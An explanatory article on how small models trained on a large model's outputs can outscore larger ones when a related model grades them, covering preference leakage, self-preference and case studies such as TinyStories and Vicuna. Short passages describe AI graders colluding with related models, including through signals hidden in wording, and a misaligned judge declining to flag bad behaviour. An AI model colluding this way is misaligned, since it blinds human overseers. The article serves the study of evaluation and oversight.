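# When small specialized models beat large ones under a large-model grader

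## How a large model can both teach and grade a small one

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, which lets it answer questions, summarize documents or write code. Developers usually measure its size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Small models have from a few million to around ten billion parameters, while the largest have hundreds of billions or more. Since about 2023, developers have used large models for two jobs that people used to do: writing the examples that smaller models learn from and grading the smaller models' answers. When one large model or two closely related ones do both jobs, the small model sometimes scores higher than models many times its size. The score may reflect real skill, but it may also reflect a writing style the small model learned from the large one, or the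 large model's bias toward text whose origin it recognizes.

### From training text to a grade

A developer starts with a set of prompts, which are questions or instructions that a user might type, sends them to a strong model (the teacher), and stores the replies. These replies are synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model. The developer then fine-tunes a smaller model (the student) by continuing its training on this narrower set of prompts and replies. For each token in a reply (a word or a piece of one), fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's token more probable. For a prompt x and a reply with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where p is the probability that the student assigns to each token given the prompt and the earlier tokens.

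This sum counts a correct drug dose and a polite opening phrase in the same way, so the student learns the teacher's style, including its headings, sentence lengths and common phrases, along with its facts and reasoning. Much of the dispute over particular scores is about how much of each a small model can absorb, which is an empirical question.

To test the student, the developer gives new prompts to it and to some larger models. Another model, the grader (often called an LLM judge), judges the answers against written criteria. The answers normally don't show which model wrote them. A script then adds up the grader's verdicts.

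The grader may be tied to the teacher in one of three ways, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Preference Leakage*: the two are the same model; one descends from the other, through fine-tuning or training on its outputs; or both belong to one family, such as different versions or sizes of GPT, with a similar architecture and much training data in common. A related grader is one that has any of these ties to the teacher or belongs to the same family as the student. Li, Sun and colleagues call the inflation of a student's score that comes from a tie between teacher and grader "preference leakage". Unrelated graders are hard to find because, as Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) point out in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, most models probably share some ancestry through training on each other's outputs or on similar data. They consider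 how to measure relatedness an open problem.

Developers have practical reasons to let one model both teach and grade. Human grading is slow and expensive, so *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) studied strong models as substitutes for human raters. Such a grader can also explain its verdicts in writing. Many tasks, such as writing a travel essay, have no set of correct answers or automatic tests to score against. Older automatic measures, which count the words an essay shares with a reference answer, reveal little about its quality. A teacher model is useful for these tasks too, because it can write good examples for the student to learn from. Developers want the strongest available model for both jobs, so they tend to choose the same one.

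### Three forms of grading

In the simplest form of grading, the grader reads one answer and gives it a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt in which the grader explains its reasoning, then gives a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The student beats a larger model if its average score on the same prompts is higher. Beyond its instructions, the grader has only its own internal idea of a good output to judge by, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) states. Scores are also likely to shift when the developer changes the grader, so a model that gets 8.2 from one grader isn't necessarily better than a model that gets 7.9 from another.

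In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Because the order of the answers can sway the verdict, Zheng and colleagues run each comparison twice with the positions swapped and count a win only when the same answer wins both times. "Beats a larger model" can mean that the student wins more than half of its direct comparisons with that model, or that it has the higher win rate against a common opponent. In the second case, the grader never compares the student's answers directly with the larger model's. Using a common opponent saves money because fifty models form 1,225 pairs but need only fifty sets of comparisons with a fixed rival.

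A win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning answers are. Suppose that on 60 prompts out of 100 the student's answers deserve an 8 and the larger model's a 7, and that on the other 40 the student's deserve a 4 and the larger model's an 8. A perfectly accurate grader would report a 60% win rate for the student, even though the student's average score would be lower (6.4 versus 7.4). A habit that makes most answers slightly more pleasing can therefore raise a model's win rate a lot.

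A rubric is a list of criteria, and the grader decides only whether the answer meets each one. Criteria can have different weights, and an answer loses points for meeting negative ones. The student beats a larger model if it earns more points. Pombal and colleagues explain that grading this way removes the problem of answer order and the need to keep a numerical scale consistent. However, the result covers only the criteria on the list, and some criteria leave more to the grader's judgement than others. A short program can check whether "the answer contains no commas", but deciding whether "the tone is reassuring" is almost as subjective as giving a mark out of ten.

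Developers can also give the grader a reference solution. Grading then becomes more like checking against an answer key, though the grader still judges whether an answer matches the reference.

### Capability, shared style and collusion

A student model may outscore a larger model when the student's own teacher grades both. If the student leads because it is better at the task, it should also lead when scored against an answer key, by graders from unrelated model families, and by human experts who do not know which model wrote which answer.

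Each of these checks has a weakness. Answer keys cover only the part of a task that has checkable answers. Experts have their own tastes and may favor tidy formatting, as the grader does. A substitute grader must judge quality about as well as the one it replaces, a condition in Li and colleagues' definition of preference leakage. Otherwise, the student's lead may shrink only because the new grader misses real merits.

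An answer key can also expose the grader's errors. Pombal and colleagues take the criteria that a model's answers objectively fail and count how often the grader passes them. They divide the error rate on answers from the grader itself, or from models in its family, by the average error rate on answers from unrelated models. A grader that is equally lenient to all models gets a ratio of 1, and a ratio above 1 means that it is more lenient to itself or its family. Because the method counts only errors, it does not treat a grader as biased for preferring its own correct answer to another model's wrong one.

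Real capability may also be narrow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which more than 100 conference participants helped to draft, defines narrow intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals in a narrow domain, such as chess, and general intelligence as the ability to do most cognitive work as well as people do. A student that has seen thousands of good examples of one task, say turning a hospital's discharge notes into plain language, may well do it better than a far larger model that nobody prepared for it. Fine-tuning may even bring out skill that the small model already had. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, call a system capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning on a modest number of good examples, makes it perform well. By that definition,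 the larger model may be just as capable and only lack such preparation. A win on one such task is therefore no evidence that the small model is better at medicine or writing in general. The claim that it beats a much larger model on questions of every sort needs stronger evidence.

Shared style would also raise the student's score, because the student has learned to write like the teacher and a related grader rates such writing highly. One proposed explanation is that a grader gives better marks to text it finds easy to predict, which includes text in its own style or its teacher's. If so, the student's lead should shrink when someone rewrites the answers to remove surface features such as layout, rhythm and stock phrases, or when an unrelated grader scores them. However, it is hard to change an answer's style without changing its quality, a difficulty that Zheng and colleagues raised in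 2023. Rewriting may also leave some of the grader's preference in place. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) separates a preference for familiar style from agreement with the opinion an answer expresses, and a student can inherit its teacher's opinions as easily as its style.

Some tastes may be common to all language models, in which case swapping one grader for another will not remove them. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separates a general taste from a particular one with a grid in which every model both writes and grades. Each cell holds the share of trials in which grader j chose text by model i over a person's text about the same thing:

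yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is a baseline, aᵢ is how much model i's writing appeals to all graders, and bⱼ is how much grader j favours model-written text, whichever model wrote it. The bracket equals 1 when a model grades its own text and 0 otherwise, γ is the extra score a model gives its own text, and e is noise. In a complete grid, γ equals the average of the cells where models grade themselves minus the average of all the others. An extra term for pairs of models from the same company captures any favouritism between them.

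Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same bias toward other models in the grader's family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) separates the two because, if graders never score their own outputs, any remaining bias toward models in their family is family preference. A student model can benefit from its teacher's preferences even if the two belong to different families, since a developer may train one company's small model on text from another company's large one.

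Agreement between a student and its grader does not by itself show collusion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and notes that among humans it usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. It also observes that a common cause can correlate two systems' choices without any messages passing between them. A student and a grader that both descend from one teacher have such a common cause, so we should expect them to agree even if neither is aware of the other. The term is therefore best reserved for two cases: the grader recognizes a related model's output and favours it for that reason, or the two coordinate, for instance through a signal hidden in ordinary wording. In both cases, the grader must be able to tell whose output it is reading.

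That requirement makes collusion testable. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) measure recognition by showing a model two texts and asking which one it wrote, or by showing it one text and asking whether it wrote it. With two texts, guessing is right 50% of the time. To test for recognition of a student, the grader would instead be asked whether a text comes from a model trained on the grader's output. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng use "recognize" and "self" only to describe behaviour, without claiming that a model has any notion of itself, and they stress that a model can prefer its own text without recognizing it. A poor result on such a test weakens the case for collusion but doesn't rule it out, because a model's answer to a direct question may not reveal everything that affects its verdicts.

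Recognition alone is not enough either, because the grader must also favour the text as a result. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tests for such favour by keeping the text fixed and changing the name of its supposed author. If the verdict changes, familiar wording cannot be the reason. But the label gives the grader information that an anonymous test withholds, so a charge of collusion in an anonymous test also needs a recognition test to show that the grader can identify related models without labels. Regard for related models is also only part of the case. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which deals with models' regard for one another within families, leaves open how far that disposition enables collusion.

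The three explanations can hold at once. A student might win 65% of its comparisons with a larger model when its teacher grades, 57% when an equally skilled unrelated grader does, and 54% when human experts do. If the experts judge quality correctly, real capability accounts for four of the 15 points above an even split. A taste that language models share could account for three more, and the tie with the teacher for the other eight. Those eight points could come from style, recognition or both. Neither changing the grader nor rewriting the answers can separate the two effects, because a grader in an anonymous test can recognize a related model only from its text, and a rewrite that removes the familiar style also removes the clue to authorship.

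### Why oversight depends on graders

An inflated leaderboard rank misleads people choosing a model, and the grader's errors matter more when its verdicts train or police other models. Scalable oversight now means using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems where human checking is too slow or too hard. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making limited human oversight sufficient for training. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were applying it to the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) describes a process in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

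Supervision here consists of labels, rewards and critiques. When people cannot produce enough of these, or cannot tell whether an answer is right, a model has to supply them or help people do so. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) describes both approaches, with a powerful model giving the feedback itself or a critic model pointing out flaws to a human annotator. Debate is a long-standing proposal in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading laboratory running such protocols in production. However, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, developers already use internal models to automate safety evaluation and oversight, although the alignment of the overseeing models remains unverified. Both statements can be true if the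 laboratories mostly use model graders without debate or similar protocols.

A large-model grader can fail by going easy on the model it checks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the term "judge-policy collusion" for when a misaligned judge chooses not to flag bad behaviour by the model under supervision (the "policy"). The paper suggests starting with the previous generation of AI as the judge, because developers have already aligned it and so have reason to expect an honest effort. The judge then also tends to be an earlier model from the same family as the one it helps train.

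## Tiny story writers graded by GPT-4

*TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023), a Microsoft Research paper, is an early case of one model family both teaching and grading. It examines how small a language model can be and still write coherent English. Models with around 125 million parameters, such as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, could rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. Coherent English might need a larger network, or the usual training text might cover so many subjects that a small network uses its capacity on facts and never masters the basics. To find out which, Eldan and Li built a dataset of short stories written in words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. The stories contain grammar, plots and some everyday reasoning, but little else.

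GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories. When simply asked for children's stories, the models produce very repetitive ones, even when set to choose words more randomly, so Eldan and Li varied the prompts. They collected about 1,500 basic words, and each prompt required a random verb, noun and adjective from the list, along with a random selection of plot features, such as dialogue, a twist, a moral or a bad ending. One prompt required the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", with dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl called Lily who decorates her room in an ancient house until thunder shakes the building and the roof falls on the decorations. In a second version of the dataset, TinyStories-Instruct, instructions come before each story, so that a model trained on it learns to follow them.

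Eldan and Li trained the student models from random parameters on these stories alone, so everything the models learned about English, including its style, came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of the models could be trained on one GPU within 30 hours.

### Marks out of ten

GPT-4 also graded the models. Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings by hand, many of which stop partway through a sentence that is hard to finish grammatically. Each model completed every opening ten times at temperature 1, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities. Eldan and Li told GPT-4 that each completion came from a school exercise in which a student had to turn the opening into a full story. GPT-4 wrote a short assessment, then scored the completion out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening, and guessed the writer's age. A model's score is the average over its roughly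 500 completions.

One opening came from the story about Lily's decorations, cut off just before the thunderclap. A 28-million-parameter model continued it by having the family shelter from the storm under a big tree. GPT-4 noted that the decorations were no longer part of the plot, gave the continuation 8 for grammar and 7 for both creativity and consistency, and estimated the writer's age at 10 to 12.

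The table below compares the scores of students with eight layers (successive stages of processing) with those of models trained on general text. Evaluation loss is the average −log p per token on stories kept out of training, so a lower loss means the student predicts unseen stories better.

| Model | Parameters | Evaluation loss | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories student | 1 million | 2.08 | 6.14 | 4.68 | 4.45 |
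| TinyStories student | 2.5 million | 1.65 | 7.23 | 5.97 | 7.10 |
| TinyStories student | 8.3 million | 1.38 | 7.72 | 6.54 | 8.02 |
| TinyStories student | 28 million | 1.20 | 8.34 | 6.85 | 8.95 |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | – | 5.27 | 3.34 | 4.22 |
| GPT-2 small | 125 million | – | 5.40 | 3.70 | 4.32 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | – | 6.27 | 4.22 | 5.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | – | 6.43 | 4.30 | 6.04 |
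| GPT-4 | not published | – | 8.75 | 8.21 | 9.93 |

The student with 2.5 million parameters beat GPT-2 large, a model about 300 times its size, on all three scores. Size still mattered among models with the same training, since the consistency score doubled between 1 million and 28 million parameters. Training on narrow data lowered the size at which coherence appears. Creativity was the hardest to learn, and the best student score, 7.13, was more than a point below GPT-4's. But GPT-4 was grading its own stories in that comparison, and Eldan and Li rescaled all the scores so that GPT-4's equal 1, which made the teacher's writing the top of the scale.

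The best-known comparison in the paper is between the 28-million-parameter student and GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, about 54 times as many. Both models continue a story in which Tom serves Jane some soup, she tastes it and makes a face, and the text breaks off at "The soup is". In GPT2-XL's version, Jane finds the soup too old. Tom scowls and compares the freshness of soup to that of her daughter, and Jane cries for more before one of them claims to like soup that is both old and fresh. In the student's version, the soup is too bitter, Tom apologizes and finds some bread and cheese, and Jane thanks him for being a good friend. The student's story clearly makes more sense, but GPT-4 never scored GPT2-XL, so the comparison is based on sample completions that Eldan and Li printed. The largest GPT-2 model that GPT-4 scored has 774 million parameters.

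Most of those samples also use temperature 0, at which a model always picks the most likely next token. That setting makes older models prone to repeating themselves. In one GPT2-XL story, a man threatens a girl with court, then jail, the hospital, the morgue and the crematorium, and she gives the same reply each time. The paper does not show what GPT2-XL would have written at the temperature used for the graded stories.

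### Testing the marks

Eldan and Li point out that the marks rise steadily as evaluation loss falls. The loss doesn't independently confirm the marks, even though it involves no grader, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the held-out stories as well as the training stories. A small model with a low loss predicts their writing well, including its style. The agreement therefore shows that models that imitate this writing more closely get better marks, which we would expect whether GPT-4 was rewarding skill or familiar prose.

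Twenty-four short prompts give better evidence of capability. They test everyday facts, simple reasoning and memory for what has just happened in a story, and readers can check the answers. When a mother gives advice for cold winter weather, the 28-million-parameter student has her recommend a warm coat, while GPT2-XL has her recommend asking a female friend to marry you. When Lily's mother refuses her a dog, the student has Lily ask her father for a cat, while GPT2-XL has her get a Chihuahua. Eldan and Li judged the answers themselves and found GPT2-XL worse than some of their students in all three groups. GPT2-XL did better on some prompts. For example, it answered that people in France speak French, whereas the 28-million-parameter student answered English. The test is small and was written by the people who built the students, but GPT-4's preferences did not affect the scoring.

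GPT-4's scores also reflect more than style. A single-layer model with 21 million parameters got none of the memory prompts right, and GPT-4 gave it 7.47 for consistency, compared with 8.95 for the eight-layer model with 28 million. Both were trained on the same stories and used much the same stock phrases, so a grader that responded only to phrasing should have scored them about equally.

GPT-4's individual scores are less reliable than its averages. In one story opening, a girl called Lucy is stuck on a wall after her ladder falls, and a park ranger shouts to her. The single-layer model has Lucy climb the ladder and rescue Lucy, and GPT-4 gave this 7 out of 10 for consistency. Another model's story contradicted only the detail that the ladder had fallen, and it got a 4.

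Eldan and Li took more trouble over copying. They cut 100 training stories after roughly the first 40%, had the students finish them, and counted how many pairs of neighbouring words in the new ending also occur in the original one:

R(T₁, T₂) = (word pairs in T₁ that also occur in T₂) / (all word pairs in T₁)

Here T₁ is the student's ending and T₂ is the original. Most of the students' endings had little in common with the originals. Comparing them with the whole training set by the same measure revealed no copied stories, and most sequences of four or five tokens in the endings never appeared in the training data. In a printed example, the closest training story had a score of 0.29.

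These checks rule out pasted text and stories with only the names changed. Eldan and Li concede that they cannot rule out subtler copying, in which a student keeps the plot of a training story and changes the details. This gap is important for the question of shared style, because a student that recombines its teachers' plots and turns of phrase would pass every check while writing exactly the sort of story its teachers write.

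The paper reports no scores from an unrelated grader or from human raters, so its figures can't show how much of the lead depends on the relationship between teacher and grader. Li and colleagues later found that the smallest student models gain most from a related grader. Little suggests collusion, though. GPT-4's instructions described the writer as a student doing an exercise, and Eldan and Li did not test whether GPT-4 could distinguish a TinyStories model's text from other text.

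The choice of comparison models is a bigger problem for the claim that small models beat large ones. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, not on stories of this kind. GPT-4 was told to expect a full story, but GPT-2 was given only the opening to continue, with nothing to indicate that the story should end. Eldan and Li did cut GPT-2's output where it began to repeat itself, which prevented some low scores. A little fine-tuning on such stories might have brought out the same skill in GPT-2, but Eldan and Li did not try it. Their result is good evidence that narrow training can make up for a great deal of size, but it leaves open whether the small model would still win if both had the same training.

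Later in 2023, *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) made it clearer how much the narrow task lowers the demands on a model. Malach trained a linear model on TinyStories. It lacks the mechanisms that ordinary language models use to relate distant words, and it scores each possible next token with little more than a weighted sum over the preceding text. Malach reports that it still often wrote plausible and grammatical stories.

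### Simple words or predictable text

Many readers took TinyStories to show that small models, like small children, learn best from simple language. In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) tested that idea by changing the vocabulary and keeping the rest of the method. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, wrote one set of stories from the TinyStories template and another from a version aimed at college graduates, with words such as "verisimilitude" and "ephemeral" in place of simple ones. By a standard readability formula, the children's stories suit second-graders and the adult ones suit readers in ninth or tenth grade, close to the level of ordinary educational web pages. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick then trained models of 262,000 to 33 million parameters from scratch, each on a single dataset: TinyStories, one of the two Llama collections, or the web pages.

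A larger Llama model, Llama-3.1-70B, rated the coherence of 1,000 completions from each model on a scale from 1 to 100. Models trained on the adult stories did about as well as models trained on the children's stories, so simple words are not what makes small models coherent. The models trained on adult stories also learned faster, scoring above 85 after one pass through the data. Models of the same size trained on web pages did poorly.

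Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick propose that small models can write coherent stories because their training text is predictable. Stories from a template reuse the same patterns, so a small model has fewer to learn. In samples of similar size, TinyStories contains about 88 million distinct four-token sequences, the adult stories about 161 million, and the web pages 574 million. To compare datasets, they divide the coherence of a student's output by the coherence of its training text. The ratio is close to 1 for all the story datasets and much lower for web text. The same grader scores both texts, so any bias toward one dataset's style should largely cancel out.

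The experiment cannot separate predictability from machine authorship, because a language model wrote every predictable dataset, while every varied one came from the web and was mostly written by people. As Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick note, text from an instruction-tuned model is also tidier, and tidiness may help a small model trained on it in ways that counting sequences does not capture. In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque had a large model rewrite human-written text in shorter sentences and plainer words while keeping its content roughly the same, then trained models of 28 to 500 million parameters on one version or the other. The plainer wording made no significant difference to general language understanding, which agrees with the finding that readability is not the main factor.

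Within simple fiction, a dataset can become more varied and still be easier to learn from. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) released a successor to TinyStories with two million stories each in English and Japanese, and with deliberately more varied grammar and plots. Their small models learned more from a given amount of text than models trained on TinyStories did.

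Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick added a check that the original paper lacked by grading with Llama-3.1-70B, which belongs to a different family from the GPT models that wrote TinyStories. It also rated the models trained on TinyStories as coherent, so their high marks from GPT-4 were not just due to GPT-4 being related to the models that wrote their training data. A bias shared by all language models could still have helped, since the Llama grader gave the stories in these datasets between 89 and 95 for coherence and the web pages only 77. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick attribute this gap to noise in web text, which is likely at least part of the reason. They checked the grader's readability scores against teachers' scores, but they checked its coherence scores against their own ranking of well-known models from weak to strong.

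The most striking score is also the one most vulnerable to bias from a shared model family. On openings from the adult stories, a student with 33 million parameters matched Llama-3.1-70B, which is about 2,000 times larger. The student's teacher, the grader, and the larger model are all Llama models. However, the teacher and grader had further training to follow instructions, while the larger model was the base version, which had only learned to continue text. The student's style may therefore be closer to the grader's than the larger model's is.

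That tie holds only when the opening comes from the dataset the student was trained on. With openings from any other dataset, the scores of these small models fell sharply, except that students of TinyStories and of Llama's children's stories could partly handle each other's. In one opening from TinyStories, a girl called Lily, who loves rice, finds a box in the park with a sign promising a prize. Llama-3.1-70B continues with a rice company that telephones to offer her a big bag of rice. The 33-million-parameter student of adult stories drifts into Lily's "joyful weeping days" and her plans for an Instagram blog. Both stories are in English about everyday things, and the student had seen a billion tokens of fiction, so the skill that let it tie with a far larger model is very narrow. Training on a mixture of story types might have widened it, but Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick did not try this.

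### The same method in Hindi, Marathi and Bengali

In *Regional Tiny Stories*, Patil, Inamdar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to three Indian languages, again with a teacher and a grader from the same model family. They considered several models as the teacher, including Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and chose OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, partly because GPT-4o gave its sample stories an average of 8.5 out of 10. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 2.2 million stories in each language, and GPT-4o graded 3,000 stories from each student model for context, completeness, creativity, fluency and grammar.

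The pattern resembles the English one. The Hindi students' overall score rose from 7.03 at 4.5 million parameters to 8.16 at 54 million, and was still 8.16 at 153 million. At 54 million, the Bengali student scored 8.02 and the Marathi one 7.81. The students learned grammar early, and context remained their weakest point.

Patil and colleagues conclude that their largest model reaches 90% of GPT-4o's performance (a score of about 8 against about 9) at a millionth of the size. The size ratio can't be right, since it would give GPT-4o 150 trillion parameters. The 90% figure is also hard to accept, because the grader gives quite high marks to very poor stories. One example in the paper, by the 5-million-parameter Hindi model, is about a boy called Mohan and his toy. Mohan decides to make a new toy out of his toy, the toys begin to fly the toy, and he sees that the toy is making his toy's toys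 more beautiful. GPT-4o was prompted to compare this with a story of its own, in which a rabbit helps a boy get his toy car out of a hole. Its response described both stories as having a similar structure and a happy ending about companionship. The Hindi model averages 7.48, which by the same calculation would be 83% of GPT-4o's performance.

One experiment in the paper comes close to changing the teacher while keeping the student and grader the same. Patil and colleagues trained a 54-million-parameter Hindi model on a machine translation of the original TinyStories. It scored 6.39, against 8.16 for the same model trained on GPT-4o-mini's Hindi stories. They blame foreign names, unnatural grammar and translation errors, all of which would make the stories worse for any reader. But GPT-4o-mini is also a close relative of the grader, so a preference for familiar style would widen the gap too.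 Scores from an unrelated grader could have shown by how much. Halder and Mukherjee (2026), in *Multilingual TinyStories*, have since published 132,942 stories in 17 other Indian languages, either written by the Indian model Sarvam-M or translated by Google's software. A GPT grader would have no such direct tie to models trained on those stories, but Halder and Mukherjee report no scores for any.

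The first version of the Hindi, Marathi and Bengali study, from April 2025, had no human raters. The published version, *Regional-TinyStories* (2025), adds Llama-3.3-70B as a second grader and a study with more than 100 people. The human ratings confirm the trends, including the advantage of newly written stories over translated ones, so that advantage does not come only from GPT-4o's grading. They also show that the automated graders systematically inflate scores. This doesn't change the gap between the small models and GPT-4o if the inflation is the same for every story, but if it is largest for confused stories like the one about Mohan, the small models are more than one mark behind.

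## Small models that imitated ChatGPT

The TinyStories models could only write children's stories. In early 2023, several research groups used the same kind of training to try to build a small general-purpose chatbot as good as ChatGPT. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's parameters private, but anyone could collect its replies. Researchers could also download Meta's LLaMA models, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Fine-tuning a LLaMA model on ChatGPT's replies cost a few hundred dollars.

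The best known of these imitation models was Vicuna, which has 13 billion parameters. LMSYS, a research group with members at UC Berkeley, Stanford and other universities, trained it on about 70,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. The group's blog post, *Vicuna* (2023), put the model's quality at more than 90% of that of ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. A footnote to the 90% figure called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

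### How GPT-4 produced the 90 percent figure

LMSYS had GPT-4 write difficult questions in eight categories, including role play, coding and Fermi problems (rough estimates of unknown quantities), and selected ten from each. For every question, it put Vicuna's answer and another model's answer in one prompt and had GPT-4 score both out of ten, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna's scores over the 80 questions totaled 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

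Dividing one model's total score by another's makes weak models look strong. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with the LLaMA model it was built from, LLaMA scored 513 and Vicuna 694. LLaMA had 74% of Vicuna's quality by this measure, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers on more than 90% of the questions. Vicuna's total also ranged from 638 to 704 depending on the model it was compared with, so each score depends partly on the other answer being graded.

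GPT-4 is a related grader because Vicuna's teacher, ChatGPT, is also an OpenAI model. This relationship can't easily explain why Vicuna came close to ChatGPT, which is at least as closely related to GPT-4. It might have helped Vicuna against Bard, which won by only 664 to 655.5, but LMSYS reported no scores from an unrelated grader. It might also have helped Vicuna on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that also relied on a GPT-4 grader. LMSYS warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics, the subjects where an answer key is easiest to make.

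### Rated like ChatGPT, but no more accurate

Claims like Vicuna's convinced many people in the technology industry that companies such as OpenAI would soon have no advantage over free models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that belief by building imitation models and scoring them by raters' opinions and by answer keys.

The researchers started from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. For broad imitation, which meant trying to copy ChatGPT across everything it does, they gathered about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a published research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They trained on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this material to separate the effect of more imitation data from the effect of a larger base model.

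About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts that the students had not seen in training. Three workers judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer, and the majority decided. GPT-4 also compared answers to the same prompts, using LMSYS's procedure. For the answer-key tests, Gudibande and colleagues used MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), Natural Questions (factual questions with short answers from Wikipedia) and HumanEval (small programming problems, checked by running the code).

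The crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on the three tests scored with answer keys, broad imitation never improved on the base model, and on some it made the student worse. On Natural Questions, accuracy fell from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for the larger one, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Using a larger base model raised both the crowd workers' ratings and the answer-key scores, while adding more imitation data did not help.

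The students had learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, Gudibande and colleagues found that the base LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, while the student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself used a list 83% of the time when it answered the same prompts again, so the student almost matched it on this measure. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 99% after only 20 million tokens.

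One of the printed answers shows that the student could copy ChatGPT's style and still get the facts wrong. The question asks how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, another way of training a model with rewards. REINFORCE learns from the rewards of whole attempts, which vary a lot by chance. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, that estimates how much reward to expect, which makes the training signal less noisy. ChatGPT gives a mostly correct answer with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. The student's answer has the same three parts and the same confident tone, but it makes two basic mistakes. The student claims that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, although REINFORCE has no critic. It also claims that actor-critic methods learn "the policy and actor simultaneously", although the actor is the policy. A reader who has never studied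 reinforcement learning would have no reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer.

Most of the crowd workers presumably lacked the knowledge or time to check the answers, and fluent, well-organized, confident text is enough to mislead people in that position. Neither family preference nor collusion can explain their ratings, because they had no tie to ChatGPT and did not know which model had written which answer. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT, and Gudibande and colleagues suggest that language models may share some human biases. Agreement with lay raters is therefore weak evidence that a grader judges accuracy well, since both may be responding to the same features.

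However, the ratings and the answer keys measured different things. People often ask a chatbot to draft or rewrite something, and tone and layout are part of the quality of the result, so some of the student models' answers may really have been as good as ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues also left coding prompts out of the human comparison because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, so the raters never saw some of the tasks on which the student models were weakest.

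Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, has since added a ranking with "style control", which tries to separate the effect of length and formatting from that of content. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cites its model's shared first place in that ranking as evidence of quality. Style control can remove the advantage of a longer or tidier answer, but it doesn't help voters recognize that a confident statement about REINFORCE is false.

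### Six thousand questions on one subject

Gudibande and colleagues also tried narrow imitation, in which the student copies its teacher on a single task. They started with ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions and generated 6,000 more by repeatedly showing ChatGPT five of the ten and asking for similar ones. The questions are short and factual, such as who sang a particular song, and each answer is a few words long.

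Training on these pairs raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 17% to 22% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 27% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model's gain closed 7 of the 11 points between its base model and ChatGPT, with a small fraction as much data as the broad training that had made the same base model worse.

The 6,000 pairs probably didn't teach the student many of the facts in the test. Gudibande and colleagues hold that a model gets its knowledge from its original training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to bring that knowledge out. Format probably mattered too, since scoring against an answer key removes the grader's preferences but can still reward the form of an answer. On Natural Questions, an answer is right only if it matches the reference exactly, which favors a student trained to reply in two or three words over one trained to reply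 in friendly paragraphs. Format may also explain some of the loss after broad imitation, and Gudibande and colleagues attribute such losses to a conflict between conversational training data and the tests.

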